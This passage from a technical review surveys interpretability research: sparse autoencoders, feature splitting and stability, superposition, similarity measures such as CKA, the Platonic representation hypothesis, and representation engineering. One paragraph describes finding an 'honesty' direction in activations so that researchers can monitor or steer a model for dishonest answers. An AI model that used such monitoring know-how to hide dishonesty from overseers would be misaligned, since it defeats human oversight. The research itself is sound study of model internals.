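Bricken and colleagues began with about the simplest language model that has an MLP block, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature and 98 per cent of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The researchers checked the top 20 examples for every neuron in the layer and found only one piece of Arabic script in total, and the neuron that correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When they removed the feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.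 They then trained a second transformer from a different random seed, and its SAE had a feature whose activations correlated with those of the first at 0.91.

The researchers had picked this feature because it was easy to test, so they also rated a larger sample. One of them scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activations to avoid judging a unit by its strongest responses alone. The median feature scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't suggest what it might represent.

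Finally, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions of them. These preserved 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides, and reconstructions from a dictionary with 131,072 entries preserved 94.5 per cent. They advised caution about these figures because rare features may account for much of what is missing, and each further percentage point may take more features to explain than the last.

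A method that works on one layer might fail on a model that people use. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many dictionary entries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary entries | Dead | Entries left (approximate) |
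|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the copies explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Some of the features are abstract. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to faults in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. A third responds to functions that add numbers, including a function that only calls another function that adds.

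Templeton and colleagues then steered the model by fixing features at chosen values. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Turning up the code-error feature made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and turning it down made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. Turning up the addition feature made it report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. These results are stronger evidence than the descriptions alone, because the researchers had based the descriptions on texts where the features were active and then intervened on texts where the features were inactive. But setting a feature to several times its natural maximum is a crude test and may push the model into states it never reaches by itself.

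Most of these features did not closely match any single neuron in an earlier layer. In a random sample, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any of those neurons. Randomly chosen features were also easier for Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to explain than randomly chosen neurons.

### A comparison with human judges

Bricken and colleagues relied on language models and one human rater, who was also an author. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 people online to compare neurons with dictionary features in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

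Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with dictionary features. In each trial, nine images that strongly activated one unit appeared on the right of the screen, and nine that didn't appeared on the left. The participant had to choose which of two more images, shown in the middle, belonged with the group on the right. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The choice should be easier if the images on the right share one clear pattern than if the unit responds to several unrelated things.

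The researchers noticed that participants could sometimes succeed without finding the pattern. If every image on the left showed a monkey, for example, participants could reject the monkey. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore chose left-hand images from the same categories as those on the right.

| Network | Categories matched? | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary features |
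|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with dictionary features than with neurons in every comparison, by between 4 and 9 percentage points. In both networks, they did better on dictionary features from deeper layers, but their results for neurons showed no significant trend with depth. The advantage of dictionary features is modest, and people did far better with neurons than Bricken and colleagues' ratings might suggest. One likely reason is that this test used only images that activate a unit strongly, and polysemantic neurons appear most interpretable on such images.

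Colin and colleagues warn against comparing models by their neurons alone, because this can hide differences in interpretability. The two networks' neurons were about equally interpretable, but ResNet50's dictionary features were clearly more interpretable than the other network's.

They explain this by saying that ResNet50 has more superposition, but the evidence for that is weaker. They measured how closely each dictionary direction lined up with a single neuron and found lower alignment in ResNet50. But features can be misaligned with neurons without outnumbering them, as the dog and snow example shows. The dictionaries also came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method than the SAE, and each had only ten entries, far fewer than the layer had neurons. The experiment is good evidence that there are better directions to look along than the neuron axes, but it does little to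 show whether there are more features than neurons.

### Good scores from untrained networks

An interpretability method should give worse results on a network that has learned nothing than on a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

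The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE with a common automated test. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used only that description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Measures of how accurately the SAEs reconstructed the activations were often similar too. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input with new random noise every time the token occurred.

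How can a random network have interpretable features? One possibility is that the text supplies them. Words and topics are sparse, since any one of them is absent from most passages. If the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of $D$ are the directions, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z.$$

$W$ changes the directions but not the sparse list, so an SAE may recover the list whether or not $W$ has learned anything. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with nonlinear layers can make their input look sparser than it was. They did not determine which effect matters more in the transformers.

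The trained and random models did have different kinds of features. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. In random models, they mostly responded to one token or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their small transformer, where the SAE found many features for single tokens and others they could not sensibly describe. Their automated scores did separate the trained network from the random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random scores in their smallest models than in their largest.

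Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score for descriptions is not enough to show that training produced the features. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Their result also doesn't weaken the evidence from the steering experiments on Claude, since a random network has no sensible behaviour to steer.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

If a model has a definite set of features and SAEs find them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

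The entries of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two dictionaries. They ran it on the encoder weights and again on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In a layer of Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries shared 42 per cent of their features. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,072 entries shared 30 per cent.

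Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, so a single training run evidently misses features that another would find.

Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-*k* SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had reported over 90 per cent agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

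The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. In feature splitting, a general feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, one of them mainly for digits, and the one with 16,384 had many more. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing likewise split into narrower ones, which made the model more likely to predict "classifier" in machine learning or "quotient" in algebra. In a related fault, feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on an input because a more specific feature activates instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

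Bricken and colleagues suspected that an ideal set of features exists, and that small dictionaries summarise groups of similar features. If so, the splitting could stop once a dictionary was large enough. But if the divisions come from the SAE instead of the model, it may never stop.

### A test of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg at Cornell University tested the idea of an ideal set in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds every activation vector from a fixed dictionary of $M$ directions, with at most $K$ active at once. They also assume that clearly different sparse codes over this dictionary never give nearly the same vector, and that the inputs cover the possible combinations of features richly enough.

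Peng and colleagues then prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries, and that none of the same size can do it with $K$. Any smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ for some vectors. For example, if only one of the three features in a plane is active at a time, the dictionary of three directions needs one number for each vector. Ordinary x and y coordinates use only two directions, but they need two numbers to describe feature 2 or feature 3 (and the numbers may have to be negative, which the theorem doesn't allow). They call the features in the unique dictionary atomic.

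The theorem doesn't show that real models are built this way. To get something testable, Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle, which concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. If such a dictionary copies the vectors nearly as well as possible, with the right number of active entries, it must still contain the most common atoms. An atom with frequency $p_i$ is sure to appear in a dictionary of size $m$ if

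$$p_i\ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where the atoms are numbered from the most common to the rarest and $C$ is a constant. This implies three predictions, which they tested on two models that turn a text into a single vector, one from Google with 3,072 dimensions and one from Nvidia with 4,096. They trained top-*k* SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts.

1. Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger sizes, at the same similarity threshold that Paulo and Belrose had used.

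2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually near zero.

3. Large dictionaries should contain both general features and the specific ones beneath them. Using known hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species, the researchers found that average recovery at every level was best in the two largest dictionaries.

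The third prediction also implies that a general feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. If an SAE has one entry for pets, it will learn a blend that responds to all of them. With two entries, it does best with "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither responds to pets in general. With three, it can have pet, dog and cat separately. Something like this happened with words beginning with "a". In the dictionary of 512 entries, one feature responded to at least 88 per cent of the words in each of four groups, those beginning "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 entries, the nearest equivalent responded to 39 per cent or less of the words in three of the groups, which now had their own features. At 131,072, a general feature again responded to at least 93 per cent of the words in every group, alongside the specific features.

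However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the small dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest. The splitting may therefore have come mainly from forcing the code to be too sparse. This still favors the theory, since it suggests that splitting is a flaw in the SAE rather than a property of the model.

All three predictions held, but they were easier to pass than they may sound. "Many" doesn't specify a number, and the guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$, the sum on the right of the condition is roughly proportional to $m^{1-\alpha}$, so it guarantees a number of atoms proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2$, that number is a constant times $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 360 for the largest dictionary. The observed agreement was much greater, which is encouraging, but the theorem didn't predict it. A rival theory could also explain it,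 because common patterns account for much of the error that an SAE is trained to reduce, and any reasonable dictionary might keep them whether or not they are atoms. Principal component analysis is also an undemanding baseline. Given Heap and colleagues' results, it would be useful to run the same comparison on an untrained model.

The results contradict Paulo and Belrose less than they seem to. Seventy per cent of a dictionary with 4,096 entries is about 2,900 features, which would be 2 per cent of a dictionary with 131,072. A core of common features could be stable while the many rare features vary from run to run. The two groups also studied different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

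### Features that are curves and surfaces

Both the SAE and the atomic theory assume that each feature is a direction. The circle of weekdays, which Engels and colleagues described in 2024, doesn't fit this assumption. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied how a Claude model tracks the length of a line of text so that it can start a new one at the right point. This count also lies along a curve, but the curve has two ends instead of closing into a circle.

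When the values of a count lie along a curve in the activation space, a dot-product readout can peak at a value partway along. If they lay on a straight line, the dot product could only rise or fall steadily from one end to the other.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is roughly a smooth curve or surface.) Dates, ages and temperatures formed smooth paths, while colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the model uses the shape.

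If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 centred on zero, an SAE can reconstruct every point from three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. Two directions wouldn't be enough, because strengths can't be negative. The SAE can also give each day its own direction. A point halfway between two of the three directions requires a strength of 1 on each, for a total L1 penalty of 2, while using its own direction would give a penalty of only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven narrow features if the dictionary has room for them.

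Bhalla and colleagues call the compact solution capture and the piecemeal one tiling. They tested SAEs with 512 entries on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions. Capture worked best when about four entries were active at a time. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes across unrelated groups of entries, and with many more, it used redundant entries with overlapping roles. In real language models, they found a mixture of capture and tiling, which they call dilution.

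This could explain several complaints about SAEs. A curve can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways, so different training runs should produce different divisions. A larger dictionary can divide the curve into smaller pieces, which looks like feature splitting. Steering with single features may be unreliable because increasing one piece pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. To address these problems, Bhalla and colleagues look for groups of dictionary entries that tend to be active together or to exclude one another, and reassemble the shape from them.

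Tiling matters for the dispute over representational optimism because it can make a good representation look like a bad one. A network might store temperature as a single smooth curve, and an SAE could still return thirty overlapping temperature features. A researcher looking for the fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe could mistake these features for evidence of it, even though the SAE introduced the split.

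Peng and colleagues think curves are compatible with atomic features. In their dictionaries, small groups of features reproduced the shapes for dates and colours, and correlations between the features' activations were enough to create such shapes. The accounts disagree about whether the pieces are natural units. Unlike a week, which has seven obvious pieces, a temperature scale has none. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, features for continuous quantities should change more from run to run than features for separate things such as famous buildings. Researchers could check this with existing dictionaries.

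### How far superposition is established

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called superposition in large language models a hypothesis. They pointed out that polysemantic neurons could have other causes, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

Bricken and colleagues give a simple example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four equally common features that never occur together. Each feature calls for a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3$ (about 0.82). If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln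 2$ (about 0.69). Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the layer never holds two features at once. The researchers met the same problem when they tried to remove superposition by allowing very few neurons to be active, and still got neurons they couldn't interpret.

The best argument for superposition is that networks appear to have far more features than dimensions. About 11.7 million entries in the largest Claude dictionary were not dead. Even if only one in a hundred of these were a separate feature that the model uses, there would be far more features than dimensions, since residual streams usually have thousands of dimensions. For the two models Peng and colleagues studied, the largest dictionaries had about 11,000 features with closely matching activations in both models, well over twice the number of dimensions in either.

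Curves weaken this argument, because an SAE can split a circle in a two-dimensional plane into a hundred pieces, and another SAE might find much the same pieces in a different model. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the dimensions that each shape needs and speaking of superposition only if the total exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer. A hundred pieces of one circle then count as two dimensions. Nobody has made this count for a large model, and the random-network results are a reason to leave out of it any features that the network merely passes through from the text.

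Still, large models probably have some superposition. Small networks develop it when features are sparse, language is full of sparse features, and thousands of dimensions seem far too few to represent everything a language model has learned. The steering results also show that at least some of the directions SAEs find affect behaviour. It is much less certain how many features a layer holds, or how much of its neurons' tendency to respond to unrelated inputs is due to superposition. Arora and colleagues have also found circuits of ordinary neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features, which removes one practical argument for using SAEs.

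A more direct test would be to look for interference. If two features overlap, strengthening one should slightly disturb how the model uses the other, by an amount predictable from the angle between their directions. In a large model, researchers would have to take those directions from an SAE, so a failed prediction could mean either that the features don't share dimensions or that the SAE's directions are wrong.

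## Measurements taken over whole layers

Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activity into pieces that depend partly on the autoencoder. Other methods treat the whole activation vector as one object, so researchers don't first have to decide what its parts are. They can compare the vectors that different inputs produce, compare one layer with another, or change a vector and observe the output.

### Comparing layers by their geometry

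Two networks that recognise photographs may have different numbers of neurons, in no shared order, so comparing their activation vectors entry by entry is meaningless. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares relations between inputs instead. For each network, the researcher calculates how similar the activation vectors are for every pair of photographs and enters the results in a table. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. It is high if, for example, each network produces similar vectors for two dogs and very different vectors for a dog and a lorry.

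Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended a closely related score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ be the same for the other network. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

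where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of neurons, but it equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, the two tables of similarities between inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The dog and snow example shows what happens when the neurons rotate. Take four pictures, containing a dog, snow, both and neither, and give each feature its own neuron. The activations are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and subtracting the averages gives

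$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the second network has the same features rotated by 45 degrees, all four entries of $Y^{\top}X$ are 0.71 or −0.71, so their squares add up to 2. $Y^{\top}Y$ is the same as $X^{\top}X$, and each has a norm of $\sqrt2$. The score is therefore $2/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2)=1$, the same as without the rotation. A researcher who matched neurons would find no correlation above 0.71 between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a random rotation would leave almost no correlation between individual neurons, but CKA would still be 1.

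Stretching does change the score, which falls to 0.78 if the second network's dog neuron has three times the activation of the first network's. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to stretching. They proved that a score which ignores every invertible linear change, including stretching, can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

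The researchers tested the scores by training ten networks of the same design from different starting weights and checking whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA was right 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and the best of several scores based on canonical correlation 15.1 per cent. Earlier researchers had searched for matching groups of neurons and found very little in common between intermediate layers. Their method missed the geometry that the networks shared because it compared layers along the neuron axes.

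CKA can also reveal a fault in a single network. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times deeper, its accuracy fell, and CKA showed that more than half of its layers were very similar to the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Examining neurons one at a time would probably not reveal this.

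However, directions with large variance dominate the CKA score, so a rare feature barely affects it. In the last hidden layer, the geometry that two networks shared had only about ten dimensions, the number of classes they had learned to recognise. CKA also can't show what any neuron does, or whether a network has one copy of a mechanism or two. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has a single dog neuron with activation $a$ and the other has two, each with activation $a/\sqrt{2}$. The two neurons contribute as much to every comparison between pictures as the single neuron does, so the score is 1.

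If one of the two neurons instead responded to dogs by day and the other to dogs at night, the score would usually fall, but many other changes would lower it too. The kind of fracture that Kumar and colleagues describe could therefore leave the score unchanged or lower it, and a researcher who had only the score couldn't tell whether the network had fractured in this way.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

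Because these scores don't require matching neurons, researchers can use them to compare a network trained on images with one trained on text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that capable networks of all kinds are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality that produces both the images and the text. The name refers to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on the wall. If the hypothesis is true, it would support representational optimists, because better networks would also have representations closer to the structure of the world.

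The researchers mainly measured the overlap between nearest neighbours, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten pictures with the closest vectors in the vision model and the ten captions with the closest vectors in the language model, then calculated what share of the pairs appeared in both lists. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, and also did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics. Among 78 vision models, those that could handle more tasks had more similar representations.

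Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this tendency to strengthen with size, which would narrow the options further. They recognise that convergence is limited because different senses carry different information, as when touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

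Later tests have narrowed the claim considerably. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can raise the scores. For two unrelated sets of vectors, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models appear more similar. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models offer more pairs, so the best score is higher by chance.

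Gröger and colleagues corrected both problems by shuffling. They reassigned the captions to the wrong pictures many times, repeated the whole procedure each time, including the search for the best layers, and found the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis, and point out that it follows from the Platonic hypothesis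 but does not imply it.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, and in such a small collection the nearest neighbour of a car may be some other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still far above chance, but the lists share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. With more to choose from, the vision model's closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

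Agreement between two vision models held steady as the collection grew, so size alone doesn't explain the fall in agreement between images and text. That agreement also held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the lists of neighbours grow to 1 per cent of the collection, which fits their conclusion that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. If so, the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction would also be about broad categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is nearly 1 per cent.

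It is less clear whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend flattened for recent models in the original set-up. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continued for newer models if the captions were clean and informative, though agreement remained well below that between models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) offers one reason captions matter. Language models differ in how consistently they encode different descriptions of the same scene, and correcting for this changes both the ranking of models and the apparent effect of model size.

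None of these tests is strong enough to establish the original claim. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis concerns one of the strictest kinds of agreement, while neighbour overlap is one of the loosest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects on philosophical grounds that correlated activity doesn't establish what either network represents, and proposes examining how networks use their representations in tasks.

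Optimists can reasonably say that networks trained separately on images and text learn many of the same categories, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Huh and colleagues argue that tasks restrict what information a capable network must encode, but this doesn't mean the network must encode each concept only once. A tendency towards simple solutions might favour a single copy, though similarity scores can't show whether it does.

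### How superposition lowers similarity scores

The scores discussed so far were too high, but superposition can also make scores too low. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that two networks can hold exactly the same features and still appear very different.

Suppose a layer encodes a list of feature strengths $z$ as $y=Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and there are more features than neurons. The similarity between the layer's vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ is

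$$y_i\cdot y_j=z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j=z_i^{\top}G\,z_j,\qquad G=A^{\top}A.$$

Each entry of $G$ is the dot product of two feature directions, so $G$ is a complete record of how much the features overlap. Now compare two networks with the same features but different directions. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, then with enough inputs both RSA and linear CKA approach

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

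where $\mathrm{tr}(G_aG_b)$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The feature strengths have dropped out, and only the overlaps matter.

A case with three features and two neurons shows how misleading this can be.

| Network | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| R | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | not stored |

P and Q both store all three features, and a ReLU readout can recover them unless the two opposite features are active together. They differ only in which features they put in opposite directions. Their matrices are

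$$G_P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of matching entries add up to 3, and the squared entries in each matrix add up to 5, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. For P and R, the same calculation gives $2/\sqrt{5\cdot 2}$, or 0.63. By this measure, P is more similar to a network that lacks one of its features than to one that has them all.

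Liu and colleagues calculated the score to expect for large layers when two networks' directions are random and independent of each other. With $m$ neurons and $n$ features, it is about $m/(m+n)$. The compressed sensing formula gives about 12 neurons, up to a constant factor, for recovering two active features out of 1,000. Two networks of that size would score only about 0.01, even though a suitable decoder could recover the same features from both.

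In simulations with 1,000 features and random directions, RSA, CKA and linear regression all behaved as the formulas predicted. The researchers then compared pairs of networks that shared between 70 and 100 per cent of their features. As in the small example, some pairs with only partly matching features scored higher than a pair with identical features, because the identical pair was more compressed.

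To fix this, they recover the features first and compare those. In one experiment, they trained pairs of encoders and decoders to compress and restore 1,024 known features, starting from different random weights. The similarity score for the compressed activity fell as compression increased. When they used one network's restored features to predict the other's activity, the score stayed near 1 as long as there were enough neurons to recover the features. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also recovered most of the lost similarity, using only the compressed activity.

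For trained networks, the researchers compared layers of two vision models, DINO and CLIP, on 10,000 photographs not used in training. In most cases, autoencoder features from one model predicted the other's activity better than raw activations did. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activity from the other's features. The features also had twice as many dimensions as the activations and came from a nonlinear encoder. For these reasons, they might have predicted better even without superposition. A fairer comparison would give the raw activations an equally flexible predictor.

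The random directions are a worst case. Dravid and colleagues counted neurons that recur across networks, which suggests that separate networks tend to give the same features their own neurons. If so, the networks' overlaps will be more alike and the scores less misleading. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that real features are correlated, which their formulas don't allow for.

Their work suggests another explanation for the Platonic trend. Larger models may score as more similar because they compress their features less, even if the features are no more alike than in small models. Less compression would still be a kind of improvement, since compression causes interference, but it wouldn't mean the models were converging on better concepts.

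### Studying a model from the top down

Similarity scores only describe a network's activity, but representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, can change it as well as describe it. In the simplest version, a researcher gives a language model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an instruction to answer honestly or dishonestly, and records the activations at some layer. The main direction in which the activations differ within pairs is the candidate direction for honesty. The researcher can then monitor the model by measuring its activity along this direction, or steer it by adding the direction to its activations.

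This method resembles steering with a sparse autoencoder, except that the researcher starts from a concept. It requires no dictionary, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. The direction also reflects any other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as tone.

Dan Hendrycks, one of the researchers behind representation engineering, and Laura Hiscott argue for this approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare neural networks to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists study without tracking individual molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out most of what the model does, including the rare cases where safety matters most.

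Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite several poor results. Explanations of neurons in BERT changed with the dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters and found that it worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Models also often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which Hendrycks and Hiscott take as a sign that organisation matters more than individual parts.

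Most of these arguments have good replies. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because physics explains how the average behaviour of molecules produces temperature and pressure. No comparable theory connects neurons to a direction for honesty, so confidence in that direction depends entirely on experiments. The argument about length holds for explanations of a whole model, but an explanation of one behaviour can be short. Gao and colleagues' explanation of how a small model closes brackets takes a few sentences and correctly predicted two unusual mistakes. If a model still works after losing a layer, other layers may be doing the same job, and researchers can only find that out by studying the parts.

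The complaint that finding circuits takes too much work is harder to answer. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each circuit, even in tiny models built to be readable. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a researcher who wants to make a large model behave better this year has more use for a direction that works than for a partial account of the model's circuits. Such a direction is evidence of what the model uses, but it doesn't show how the model computed it.

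*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) shows why it helps to combine similarity scores with interventions. Yuan and Su wrote 18 reasoning problems in six forms, including English, Chinese, Python and mathematical notation, with three versions of each, and gave them to five open models. CKA between different forms reached 0.73 to 0.87, which suggests that the models encode the reasoning in much the same way whatever the form. In RSA, however, the table of similarities between inputs correlated more strongly with whether two inputs had the same form (0.43 to 0.53) than with whether they posed the same kind of problem (0.10 to 0.20).

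Yuan and Su then averaged the activations for each kind of problem over all its forms and found the ten directions in which these averages differed most. When they copied only the activity along these directions from one form to another, the model kept 90 to 96 per cent of its ten most likely next tokens, compared with 44 to 56 per cent when they copied the whole vector. Copying along the ten directions would preserve most of these tokens if the directions carry the problem's content, but also if they hardly affect the output. The researchers' argument therefore depends on their other result, that removing the directions disrupted the model.

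### Averaged Jacobians and a workspace in Claude

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a much larger study of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens to look for the part of a model's activity that the model could put into words.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when each number in an earlier vector changes slightly. For one prompt, it mixes the general effect of an activation with the particular use that the prompt makes of it. The researchers therefore averaged over a thousand prompts, and over all pairs of a position $t$ and the same or a later position $t'$:

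$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

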